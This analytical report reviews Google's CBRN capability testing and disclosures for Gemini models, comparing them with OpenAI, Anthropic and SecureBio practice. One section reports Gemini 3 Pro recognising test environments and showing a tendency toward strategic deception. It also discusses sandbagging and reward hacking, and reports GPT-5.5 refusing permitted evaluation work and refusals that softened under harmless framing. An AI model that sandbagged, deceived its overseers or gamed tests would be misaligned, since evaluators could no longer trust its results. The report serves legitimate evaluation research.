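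*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a Frontier Model Forum report on industry practice, says testers' effort should match what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve. Some attackers could remove a model's restrictions, while others would rely on ready-made tools and common jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Google would learn little about a lone attacker from tests using software that took a team of engineers a year to build, unless somebody published that software. The report also recommends a margin for better techniques, since these often spread quickly after a release and could let a model pass a test it fails today.

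Reed and colleagues compared several companies' reports on chemical and biological tests. Listing elicitation conditions in detail was one of the things that all the companies did less well. Google gives many of these details for its cyber tests but few for its CBRN tests.

### Refusals

When a model refuses to answer test questions, its score can make it look as if it doesn't know the answers. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends keeping "low-refusal" versions of a model for testing. Even attackers with few resources can often get past ordinary safety training with jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning (a short round of extra training).

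Google tested Deep Think's CBRN capabilities without the mitigations it later added for release, which included measures to block dangerous answers. But a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can still refuse them when its filters are off. Google doesn't say whether it reduced Deep Think's trained tendency to refuse, or how many CBRN questions the model refused. It also doesn't give a refusal rate for Gemini 3 Pro or describe the safeguards on the version its own experts tested.

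Reporting the refusal rate would help readers interpret the results. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right. Its score is 30% if refusals count as wrong and 75% if they are left out. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 30% to 90%. 75% is a good estimate of that score only if the refused questions were about as hard for the model as the rest.

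### Prompts, tools and attempts

The table compares the conditions that Google reported for two kinds of test on Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Cyber tests | CBRN tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 75 per challenge; one success is enough | Multiple-choice questions repeated and averaged; no number for open-ended questions |
| Tools | Command line, Python, a reader for long files, web search | Not stated |
| Prompting | A set routine for planning each step, with up to five tries to fix an invalid command | Fixed questions, some in series; red-teamers chose their own |
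| Version | Final version | Full set on an earlier version; multiple-choice scores also shown for the final one |

Whether a model appears capable can depend on how many attempts it gets. A model with a 2% chance of solving a cyber challenge on each attempt has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, 78% in 75 and 98% in 200. Google used between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the model and the challenge, and raised the number for newer models so that rare successes would show up.

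Averaging over repeated attempts is easier to defend for CBRN questions than for cyber tasks, because a beginner often can't tell which of many answers is right, whereas a cyber attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked. Still, if Google's experts read only one answer to each open-ended question, they would have an 80% chance of missing a good answer that the model gives one time in five.

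Google also gave 3 Pro more tools and longer limits in the cyber tests than earlier models had. It acknowledged that this meant the models could not be strictly compared, but considered it more important to measure the newest one accurately. For open-ended CBRN questions, it had instead kept the prompts the same from model to model, although a prompt written for an old model may not bring out what a new one can do.

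It matters more that Google doesn't say whether the tested model could search the web. Google found that 3 Pro's answers lacked the detail an attacker would need, and a search tool might supply that detail. The attacker in Google's scenarios has internet access, so the realistic comparison is between a person with search and a person with both search and Gemini. The result is more reassuring if the tested model had a search tool, because without one its answers may have been less detailed than those a real user would get. Google could disclose this without helping anyone build a weapon.

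### When the model does the work itself

Google's published CBRN tests for Deep Think and 3 Pro consist of questions or conversations. In an agentic test, the model works toward a goal over many steps, running software and reading the output. Google's cyber tests work this way, but Google describes no such test with biological software for either model.

A model that can run its own code can catch its mistakes. Suppose a model writes a program to analyse weather records in ten steps and gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The program will work about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the model can run the program and repair half of its mistakes, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the program works about 60% of the time. An examiner who reads only the first draft would underestimate what the model can do when it can run code.

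The user also needs less skill when the model can operate software. A beginner who couldn't follow instructions for a specialist program might only have to state a goal and let the model run the program. The model still can't do the physical work unless it controls laboratory equipment, so an agentic test doesn't replace a laboratory trial.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with question sets and agentic tests. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions for a week, with OpenAI's biology filter turned off. On the question sets, the newer version scored 52.0% for virology, 56.2% for molecular biology, 64.7% for work with certain human pathogens and 53.2% for rare expert knowledge. It outscored every human expert who had taken the virology test. Of the models SecureBio had evaluated, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. The newer version of GPT-5.5 refused none of the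 virology or molecular biology questions, 0.1% of the pathogen questions and 4.9% of the questions on rare expert knowledge.

SecureBio ran two sets of agentic tests. The first had three tasks, including writing code to run a laboratory robot. The second had nine tasks in a protein design project, where the model could use specialist biological AI programs. On the first set, GPT-5.5 outperformed the median human expert but didn't exceed the best earlier AI score on any task, although it had set a new record on the virology questions. Its biological reasoning was strong, but it sometimes made simple errors, such as submitting code with the wrong indentation.

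The model refused so often on the protein design project that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. The filter was off, so these refusals came from the model itself. It had answered nearly every exam question but often refused to carry out sensitive tasks. A developer that finds hardly any refusals on its question sets could therefore wrongly assume that refusals won't affect its agentic tests.

GPT-5.5 sometimes refused a task, offered a safer alternative, and then did work that partly or fully solved the original task. On one task, every run contained a refusal, but the model still earned points. SecureBio's corrected scores leave out any run with a refusal. This keeps refusals from being counted as inability, but it also discards some evidence of what the model can do, from runs where it refused and then helped.

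Correcting scores for refusals can also make comparisons unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen questions and outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Those questions may have been easier or less sensitive than the ones it refused.

Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours talking to the two versions. They found that a harmless-sounding explanation could sometimes weaken a refusal, but refusals still kept them from finding out how much virology the models knew. Even a test with the filter off can therefore understate what a model could do for someone who removed its trained refusals. SecureBio published its tools, numbers of runs and many of its refusal rates, but not the solutions to its tasks, so Google could probably disclose similar details safely.

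### Earlier versions and released versions

Google tested a preliminary version of Deep Think that differed slightly from the one it released. The prompt guiding the model's reasoning was different, and Google later changed how it ran the model so that it could handle longer answers better. Google didn't think these differences meaningfully affected its assessment. They matter little to the alert, since the preliminary version triggered it. They could matter more to Google's later conclusion that Deep Think had not reached the CCL, if that conclusion relied on the same tests. Making a weapon involves long sequences of steps, which the released version might handle better.

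For Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran its full set of CBRN tests on a "similar earlier version", which the outside testers also used. It then compared the final version with the earlier one using general capability tests and found no material change. As a precaution, it ran limited further CBRN tests on the final version and decided the results didn't justify repeating the full set. The final version has published multiple-choice scores, but the full rounds of expert grading and red-teaming, which Google relied on more heavily in its decision, used the earlier version.

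A company that restarted its slow expert tests after every adjustment might never finish, so it has a practical reason to test a similar version of the model and use automated measurements to check later changes. But in April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described methods for doing this as "not yet reliable" and warned that models with similar general scores can differ in a narrow area that matters for risk.

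The limited CBRN tests on the final version partly address this worry. Google doesn't say what those tests covered, how much time separated the two versions, or how large a change it would have considered material. A jump from harmless to dangerous seems unlikely between two versions with similar general scores, but a modest improvement in one part of chemistry or biology would be easier to miss.

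### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, so awareness alone doesn't show that a score is too low. However, a model that recognises a test could behave differently than it would with a real user.

Sandbagging mainly makes reassuring results less reliable, because a model can hide knowledge more easily than it can fake it. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 models, 722 scored low on a multiple-choice test, and only 2 of those (0.3%) were dangerous. If 10 of the dangerous high scorers had deliberately scored low instead, 12 of 732 low scorers (1.6%) would be dangerous. A low score would still be informative, but a developer could no longer treat it as close to proof of safety.

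The Deep Think model card describes spot checks for faulty test runs and for reward hacking (getting credit without doing a task as intended), but mentions none for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). For 3 Pro, Google ran automated checks for sandbagging in every domain, including CBRN. Its staff also read transcripts for signs of sandbagging or awareness of being tested, but Google reports doing this only for the tests on machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers don't want).

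The readers found several transcripts in which 3 Pro clearly recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but they found no sandbagging. Some of the signs of awareness were subtle, and the readers found them by reading transcripts manually, so the lack of reported manual reading for CBRN is a significant gap. A multiple-choice exam is also very easy to recognise as a test.

Two findings give reason to doubt that 3 Pro deliberately underperformed. Google judged 99.98% of the sampled records of its reasoning comprehensible and 99.85% informative about its output, so a plan to underperform would probably have shown up in them. The model also solved only one of four challenges that required it to act without arousing suspicion, but this evidence is weaker because a sandbagging model might have failed them on purpose. Outside testers did find that 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards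 strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google thought this tendency very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was poor at stealth.

Google also briefly examined outputs from 3 Pro's training and found at least one example of evaluation awareness. It warned that awareness of oversight during training may make sandbagging more likely. In October 2026, Google gave evaluation awareness a separate CBRN subsection in the Gemini 4 Argon report. Zvi described that model's awareness as "much higher", with an unclear effect on the results.

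## Outside testers and what the published reports disclose

Google also asks outside specialist groups to test its models for CBRN risks. These groups run structured tests, question the models more freely, and red-team them. Google summarises their findings in its own reports.

### What the testers found

Outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was still under way when Google released the model in August 2025, so it published only interim results. The testers found that the model was good at distilling complex questions and better at planning than earlier models, and that its answers were sometimes specific enough to act on. But the answers varied, and some contained errors or inconsistencies that only an expert would notice. The same groups had regularly tested earlier Gemini models and generally concluded that those models could offer high-level strategies but couldn't turn their knowledge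 into a complete, error-free procedure.

The chemical and biological testers red-teamed Gemini 3 Pro using attack scenarios. According to Google, they found that the model might save time for users with technical training but had minimal and sometimes negative value for people with less training.

A model can have negative value because bad advice wastes time. Suppose repairing an old radio takes 10 hours with a search engine and 6 hours with a correct plan from a chatbot. The chatbot's plan is right 70% of the time. When it is wrong, a trained repairer notices after an hour and goes back to searching, so the job takes 11 hours. The repairer averages 7.5 hours (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 11), 2.5 hours less than with search alone. A beginner who works for 10 hours before noticing the mistake, then starts again with the search engine, averages 10.2 hours (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 20), slightly more than with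 search alone.

Google attributed the poor results among less trained users to answers that lacked detail and offered little beyond public sources. That would explain why the model helped them so little, but missing detail alone wouldn't usually leave someone worse off than searching would. Hidden errors like Deep Think's could, though Google doesn't mention any in its summary of these results.

The radiological and nuclear testers rated Gemini 3 Pro's potential for malicious misuse as "moderate" on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic. They found its answers too incomplete and too hard to act on to give significant uplift. Google doesn't define the four levels, so a reader can't tell how close "moderate" is to "significant".

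Google called this rating consistent with its own results, although its red-teamers had found "minimal uplift" in all four domains. The two ratings may measure different things, since a model could have some potential for misuse even if it tells people only what they could find online. But the groups also gave different reasons. Google's red-teamers thought the nuclear answers were generally actionable but not new, whereas the outside testers found the radiological and nuclear answers not actionable enough. These findings don't conflict if the outside judgement mainly reflects the radiological answers, which Google's experts also found short on detail. Otherwise, the two groups disagreed about the nuclear answers but still reached the same conclusion.

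### How independent the testers are

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It looks at four aspects of outside testers' independence: their affiliation, control over their methods, control over their access to the model, and freedom to publish.

Google's outside testers belong to separate organisations and use their own methods, although Google chooses them for their expertise and experience in testing models. Their access to the model and freedom to publish are harder to judge. In its accounts of the CBRN testing, Google doesn't name the groups or state how long they had the model, how much control they had over their access, or whether they may publish their findings.

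Google also pays its testers, which the Future of Life Institute treats as a limit on their independence. Specialists can't be expected to work for free, so payment alone is a weak objection. A tester that gets most of its income from Google has more reason to be lenient than one with many clients, but outsiders can't tell which kind Google uses without knowing the testers' names.

One commentator on Zvi's blog couldn't understand why Google had left its outside testers unnamed and could only hope they were reputable. Anonymity may be justified in some cases, for instance if a group handles nuclear secrets that would make it a target for spies. But OpenAI named SecureBio and an American government institute as its outside biology testers for GPT-5.5, and SecureBio published its own account of the work. Anthropic lets its outside testers publish independently after a review in which it may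 remove material.

Google doesn't make clear how many groups tested Gemini 3 Pro, because it refers to "the third party evaluator(s)" in each pair of domains. The number matters because if each group has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability, three groups working independently would all miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). They would all miss it more often if they used similar methods, since they might then share blind spots.

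In the Deep Think card, Google described the outside testing as "similar to an external audit". An auditor would usually examine the company's own work, for example by reading its test records, regrading a sample of answers and checking whether the conclusion follows. The outside testers examine the model instead. Their results can support Google's conclusion about the model, but they are weaker evidence that the company's internal testing is sound. Google nevertheless took the outside results for 3 Pro as confirmation that its approach was effective.

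The Future of Life Institute found no mention of an independent review of internal safety tests at any of the nine companies it assessed. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. A developer may pay the auditor only if the payment doesn't depend on the result, and must publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit will cover whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its safety framework, so a company that faithfully carries out poor tests could still pass.

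### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card or safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent breach of Google's public commitments. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major public models more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as Google could responsibly disclose them. Google had also promised in Seoul in May 2024 to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing its models' risks.

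Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, found such delays at Google and its competitors especially disappointing because the companies had made the promises voluntarily. He argued that if they couldn't keep even their most basic commitments, they were releasing models too quickly, and lawmakers should impose clear requirements. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared the situation to selling a car or plane before looking into its safety.

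Google DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It didn't answer Nolan and Kahn's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

Google published a first model card on 16 April and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". By 9 May, about six weeks after the launch, it had added CBRN results to the card. Google reported that the model had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL) but had reached an alert threshold for cyber attacks.

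The critics were right that the documentation came too late to be useful when the model was released. It is less clear whether Google broke the White House pledge, because the wording Nolan and Kahn quote sets no deadline. Wachter's comparison is fair only if Google left important tests until after the launch, and Google's statements don't establish whether it did. The spokesperson mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" but did not specify the CBRN tests. In the May card, Google said its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL, but it did not say when it had run the CBRN tests on 2.5 Pro.

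The May card also left out the outside testers' findings, since Google chose to report "solely on internal evaluations" for CBRN. This mattered most for chemistry, because Google's own expert-graded questions didn't cover it and the only published evidence was multiple-choice scores.

The commentator on thezvi credited Google with doing better on Gemini 3 Pro by publishing the safety results alongside the model instead of a month later.

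### Gemini 3 Pro and the reporting standard

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria in six groups. They consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies, and tried to avoid asking for anything dangerous or very laborious to publish. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

The table informally compares the CBRN section of Google's Gemini 3 Pro report with the six groups. It is not a score from McCaslin and colleagues. Because the standard was written for question sets, the table includes the red-teaming and the laboratory trial only as evidence for Google's conclusion.

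| Group | What the standard asks for | What Google reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Actor, route to harm and capability behind each test; scores that would indicate or rule out danger; a sample question | Type of actor; multiple-choice scores are only an indirect signal | Specific routes to harm; scores that would count as high or low; a sample question |
| Test content | Number and format of questions; origin of the marking scheme; graders and their agreement | Question formats; names of two outside benchmarks | Number of open-ended questions; marking scheme; graders and their agreement |
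| Scores | Typical or best results; uncertainty; results under other conditions | Chart of multiple-choice scores; which changes were statistically significant | Any figures for open-ended answers |
| Human baselines | People's scores and who they were, or a reason for having none and another comparison | Comparisons with earlier Gemini models and with the web | Human scores, or a reason for leaving them out |
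| Conditions | Exact version; active safeguards; prompts and tools | Full tests used a "similar earlier version"; shuffled options; some questions in series | Exact version; safeguards; tools |
| Interpretation | Conclusion tied to evidence; what would disprove it; forecasts; time for analysis before release; disagreements | A conclusion tied to several kinds of evidence | What would have disproved it; a forecast; time allowed; whether anyone disagreed |

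Google does best on interpretation, at least in explaining which evidence led to its conclusion. Readers can follow the argument but have few numbers to check it against.

Google could have filled some of the gaps with a sentence. Human experts' scores on the virology test were already public, and Google could have quoted them with a note about the difference in marking. Under the standard, a company gets no credit for information that appears only in another document, because readers could easily miss it. Few people reading a safety report will look up three benchmark papers to interpret one chart, so the rule seems reasonable, even if it can seem harsh when a benchmark's paper is easy to find.

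Stating in advance what a score would mean is harder. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a laboratory troubleshooting test on which beginners average 60%. Before testing, the developer and an outside party agree that a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, and leads to more testing. Publishing such a rule would not reveal how to build a weapon.

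Forecasts also let readers check a company's judgement. In the May 2025 card, Google forecast that models developed before its next regular round of tests were unlikely to reach the CBRN threshold. Less than three months later, Google couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached the threshold. It eventually decided that Deep Think had not, so the forecast held, but the result was closer than readers of the May card would have expected.

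McCaslin and colleagues assess only the reporting, so even a perfect score on their standard wouldn't show that a model was safe or that its tests were good. The standard would also help most with multiple-choice scores, which Google relies on less than red-teaming. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the same criteria to be useful for red-teaming and trials with people, but think those methods need additional criteria.

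### How Google compares with other developers

For its index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and had seven experts grade nine companies. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each received a C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+, and the other five got a D− or an F. The institute placed Google slightly behind OpenAI and Anthropic because its model cards were less detailed.

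The index's entries on chemical and biological testing show the difference. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported using 350 virology questions, and 108 questions on laboratory procedures that 19 people with PhDs had also answered. On another of its tests, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that nine biology experts and two chemistry experts red-teamed the model. It also tested "helpful-only" versions, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Meta tested a helpful-only version of its Muse Spark model too.

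The entry for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro describes the kinds of test but doesn't include the number of questions or experts, any human scores, or any mention of testing a helpful-only version. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute credits the leading companies as a group with testing helpful-only versions, so a reader who skips the detailed entries could think Google had reported doing so.

Much of the Gemini 3.1 Pro entry describes tests of Gemini 3 Pro, because Google's card for the newer model refers readers to the older model's report for details. The entry also lists the laboratory trial, whose participants used Gemini 2.5 Pro. This makes it hard to tell which tests Google repeated on 3.1 Pro.

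Google has had an advantage in the range of its tests. The Future of Life Institute recorded in its previous edition, from winter 2025, that Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in all four CBRN domains, while Anthropic had run no chemical tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the same edition, the Institute credited Google with human baselines. That is hard to reconcile with Google's CBRN chart, which compares the model only with other Gemini models.

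None of the nine companies had tested the flagship model covered by the 2026 index in a trial with people. Anthropic had run trials for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI hadn't mentioned a randomised trial since its report on GPT-5. Google is therefore fairly typical in relying on a trial of an earlier model.

The grades are a rough guide to CBRN testing. They also cover other risks, such as cyber attacks, and each reviewer could choose how to weight each factor. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on companies' disclosures and couldn't verify their claims, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes little could look much like one that hardly tests. The index predates Gemini 4 Argon, for which Google published a much longer safety report.

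### What secrecy protects

Google withheld the details of the threat models it used for Deep Think "to prevent misuse". This is a good reason, because a threat model identifies the steps that are hardest and most important to an attack. An attacker could learn from a published one which routes experts take seriously and where to concentrate effort. Publishing a list of dangerous questions that Gemini answered well would be worse, because people could copy the questions.

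Google could safely publish more about its tests than it does. Describing the weaknesses that testers found could help someone misuse a model, so there is good reason to withhold those details. That reason doesn't apply to sample sizes, how closely graders agreed, or what Google committed in advance to do if a test went badly. Publishing these would help readers judge how seriously to take a claim that a model is safe.

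A decision rule is the hardest of these to publish. Google makes what it calls a "holistic, expert-led decision", which lets its experts respond to a danger that a rule might not cover. With a fixed rule, a company might also design its tests so that its model barely passes. But Google could publish a rule and still depart from it if it explained why. For example, it could commit, without naming the scenarios, to treating a model as having reached the CCL if most of its experts thought the model doubled an attacker's chance of success in any of them.

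McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when details are too dangerous to publish, the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. They would not penalise a company that did this for leaving out sensitive information. Google accepted a similar arrangement in Seoul, where companies agreed to share with their home governments the details they couldn't make public. The CBRN section of the Gemini 3 Pro report contains no statement from an independent body.

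Some of Google's omissions are hard to explain by security concerns, because it has published the same kind of information before. It disclosed how many experts had red-teamed Deep Think, even though that model had triggered an alert. Three months later, it described the red-teaming of Gemini 3 Pro but did not say how many experts took part.

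## From test results to a verdict, Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

After testing a Gemini model, Google decides whether the model has reached CBRN Uplift Level 1, its Critical Capability Level (CCL) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has decided that most Gemini models have not. It left the question open when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. In October 2026, it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the level in biology.

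### One decision from many results

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had experts review all the test results together and decide whether they could rule out additional expected harm at a severe scale in the scenarios they had assessed. Google doesn't average its test results. An average could hide serious danger in a single scenario.

Ruling out harm gets harder as the number of scenarios grows. Suppose the experts assess ten scenarios and are 95% sure, for each one, that the model adds too little harm to matter. If their errors are independent, they can be only 60% sure about all ten (0.95¹⁰). To be 95% sure about all ten, they would need to be 99.5% sure about each. But one mistaken belief about how much detail a beginner needs would affect every scenario, so the errors are not independent and the real figure is between 60% and 95%.

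In his review of the Argon report, Zvi observed that AI companies increasingly rely on overall assessments of this kind. He thinks these assessments work in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one that only wants to look safe. The three major laboratories' decisions have seemed reasonable to him so far, but he complained that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

### What "cannot rule out" means

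Google makes the decision with a safety margin for uncertainty, including the limits of its tests and threat models. If the experts can't rule out that a model has reached the CCL, Google labels it "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards to match.

Google gives no figures for the margin, so these are invented. Suppose Google counts 1,000 additional expected casualties as severe. Its experts' best estimate for a new model is 400, but they think the true figure could be up to four times as high, or 1,600. They therefore can't rule out that the model has reached the CCL, even though they think it probably hasn't.

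Google could later clear this model in three ways. More research might show that the estimate is off by at most a factor of two, which would keep the best estimate at 400 but lower the upper end to 800. Research might instead lower the best estimate to 200, with an upper end of 800. Or Google might decide that only 2,000 or more casualties count as severe, so the original range of up to 1,600 would pass. The public would see the same change of verdict in all three cases, but people would learn something new about the model only in the first two.

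The label also covers a wide range of beliefs. Experts can't rule out that a model has reached the CCL whether they think the chance is 5% or 50%. Google doesn't say how small the chance must be before its experts may rule it out. Another company that uses the same phrase may be applying a stricter or looser standard.

Google can still release a model that has the label. It launched Deep Think with filters, usage monitoring and the power to close abusive accounts, after its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed an internal safety case for these measures. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that if a model were reaching a CCL without appropriate safeguards, "we would not be launching".

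King's statement may not apply to every kind of access. Axios reported in the same article that Google was expanding access to its models for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners. Under the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), these are "low-risk" restricted releases and not public launches.

Google's description of the label sets no deadline for settling the question and doesn't require the company to publish how it did so, and both omissions mattered for Deep Think.

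### The verdicts

The table gives Google's published verdicts on the CCL and on the alert threshold below it.

| Model | Date of verdict | FSF version | Alert threshold for CBRN | CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 2.0 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 2.0 | Reached | Undecided; "not met" by November 2025 |
| 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3.0 | Not reached | Not reached |
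| 3 Flash | December 2025 | 3.0 | Google referred to the 3 Pro results | Google referred to the 3 Pro results |
| 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.0 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 4 Argon | October 2026 | 3.1 | Probably reached for biology, judging by the word "approaching" | Google cannot rule out that the model is "approaching" it, for biology |

Google runs a full round of tests before the first outside release of a new frontier Gemini model. It tests again if a later version shows meaningful new abilities or a material improvement in general capability checks, so not every model gets its own full round.

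Between rounds of testing, Google relies on what it calls a "safety buffer". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that if a frontier model is below the alert threshold, the company can assume that no model developed before the next regular tests will reach the CCL. This holds only if models can't improve in that time by more than the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL.

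Deep Think may have crossed the whole buffer in a single step, which shows how the assumption could fail. Google caught the jump because it also tests outside the regular schedule when a model looks exceptional, and it gave Deep Think a full round of tests for that reason. The buffer therefore depends on staff noticing that a model is unusual, and general capability checks could miss an improvement confined to one part of biology.

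### How Deep Think's verdict changed

In August 2025, Google judged that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in "certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold. Its experts had found areas where the model gave significant uplift, but also gaps in the model's information. Google said it needed a more detailed study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL.

Google answered the question in November, when its report on Gemini 3 Pro said that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". Google had left the question open until then, so it had no earlier finding to confirm. It doesn't describe the analysis or say who carried it out.

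It also doesn't say which definition of the CCL it used. Version 3.0 of the FSF, which bases its definition on expected harm, replaced version 2.0 in September, between the two verdicts. Google mentions the updated FSF only in the next sentence, which is about Gemini 3 Pro, so it probably judged Deep Think by the old definition. In that case, the new wording can't explain the change, and Google must have lowered its estimate of the danger or become more certain of it. If Google used the new definition, that may explain why the verdict changed.

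New evidence arrived during those months. Outside testers were still working on Deep Think when Google released it, and the laboratory trial with novices, which ended in August, found no large benefit from mid-2025 models. The trial's participants used Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Deep Think. Google doesn't connect either piece of evidence to the decision, though either could have given it good reason to be less worried.

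The change made little difference to users at the time because the safeguards had been in place since launch. It matters more as a precedent, because Google warned the public that one of its products might be able to give serious help with a weapon of mass destruction, then withdrew the warning three and a half months later without giving reasons that anyone could examine.

### A stronger model with a lower verdict

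In the same report, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold. Going by the verdicts alone, the newer model was further from being dangerous than Deep Think, which Google had released in August. This is surprising, because 3 Pro had done better than Deep Think on tests of general laboratory biology and about as well on the virology test.

Google's explanation is that the updated FSF is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It says its assessments used to focus mainly on what a model could do in isolation, and now look more directly at the additional harm that might result.

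There is a good case for the change. Deep Think triggered the alert largely because it had technical knowledge useful in some stages of an attack. If a lack of materials or skill would stop nearly everyone anyway, that knowledge adds little harm, and a threshold based on harm should take those barriers into account.

The obvious objection is that Google changed the measure just after one model set off the alert, and the next model passed. Google wrote the new definition, applied it and benefited from the result. The new definition is also harder for outsiders to check. They can get some idea of what a model knows by using it, but they can't see Google's estimates of how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage each successful attack would do.

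Suppose a family's smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast. They replace it with a heat alarm, and the next morning they burn the toast badly and hear nothing. The silence could mean that the new alarm is better at ignoring toast or that it is worse at detecting fires.

### Evidence that would settle it

The family could start by putting both alarms in the same kitchen. Google could do the equivalent by judging both models under both definitions, but it has published only half of the results:

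| | Version 2.0 definition | Version 3.0 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached | Not published |
| 3 Pro | Not published | Alert threshold not reached |

If 3 Pro would also have been below the old alert threshold, its lower verdict came from something about the model or the evidence, not from the new definition. If 3 Pro would have reached the old threshold and Deep Think would have been below the new one, the new definition explains the whole difference. The results could also be mixed, with both models below the new threshold and only Deep Think reaching the old one. In that case, 3 Pro would have been below the threshold under either definition.

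Google could fill in the empty cells with fairly little extra work. It already has both models, its scenarios and the summaries of what a web search provides. A panel of experts could read answers from both models, without knowing which model produced each one, and judge them under each definition. Google would not have to publish the answers or name the scenarios.

Filling in the table would show whether the new definition lowered the verdict, but not whether it is better. The nearest thing to a direct test of that would be a laboratory trial with harmless tasks, using a model that the old definition flags and the new one doesn't. If people with the model did no better than people with a search engine, the old definition was probably raising false alarms. If they did much better, the new definition might be missing something important.

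A trial of this kind can test only the chance of success, so outside specialists in terrorism and public health would have to review Google's estimates of attempts and damage. The drafting history would be a third kind of evidence. If it showed that Google had settled on the new definition and its alert threshold before seeing Deep Think's results, nobody could reasonably suspect that Google had designed them to let the next model pass.

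Some of the published evidence supports Google's explanation. Google rewrote its cyber threshold around expected harm at the same time, and dropped the test of whether a model cut the resources needed for an attack by a factor of ten. Gemini 3 Pro still reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks under the new wording, as 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had under the old. Google also kept its CBRN safeguards on 3 Pro as a precaution, so it gained less from the lower verdict than it might have.

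Google did gain some freedom, because a company can more easily relax safeguards it keeps as a precaution than safeguards its own policy requires. The cyber comparison is only suggestive, because Google could have set a stricter new threshold for one domain than for the other.

The new definition probably accounts for at least part of the lower verdict, since Google cites the updated FSF when it reports that 3 Pro was below the alert threshold. The verdict may still be right, because a better measure sometimes shows that an earlier warning was excessive. But Google did not publish enough for others to compare the old and new measures, as a company should when the change favours it.

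### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Flash models

Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, mainly in Deep Think mode, so its results can also be compared with those of the model that had set off the alert. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was also below the alert threshold for CBRN.

However, Google's description of the model's answers had become more worrying. In November, it had called 3 Pro's information accurate and "occasionally actionable". Three months later, it called 3.1 Pro's "highly accurate and actionable". Google still judged that 3.1 Pro did not give new, or sufficiently complete and detailed, instructions for the critical stages of an attack. The newer model seems to have lacked usable detail mainly for those stages, whereas 3 Pro had lacked it in general.

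This explains why 3.1 Pro had not reached the CCL, but not why it was below the alert threshold. A model that is accurate and actionable but fails at critical stages could easily be close enough to the CCL to warrant an alert. Deep Think had reached the 2025 alert threshold with answers that Google described in rather weaker terms, so 3.1 Pro would probably have reached it too. Google may have had good reasons for setting the new threshold higher, but its card for 3.1 Pro doesn't include them.

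Testing CBRN mainly in Deep Think mode may not always show the model at its best, because Google's cyber results suggest that extra reasoning doesn't always help. Google DeepMind tested 3.1 Pro's cyber skills with and without the mode, and found that the model performed considerably worse with it after accounting for the cost of running the model. Even with a great deal of computing power, the model didn't appear more capable in Deep Think mode. The risk for CBRN testing seems small, because planning a long piece of scientific work is the sort of task where extra reasoning should help.

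The Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) refers to the company's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. This shortcut is reasonable if the smaller model is weaker in every way that matters for CBRN, since a model less capable than a harmless one should also be harmless. The shortcut becomes riskier as newer Flash models catch up with older Pro models.

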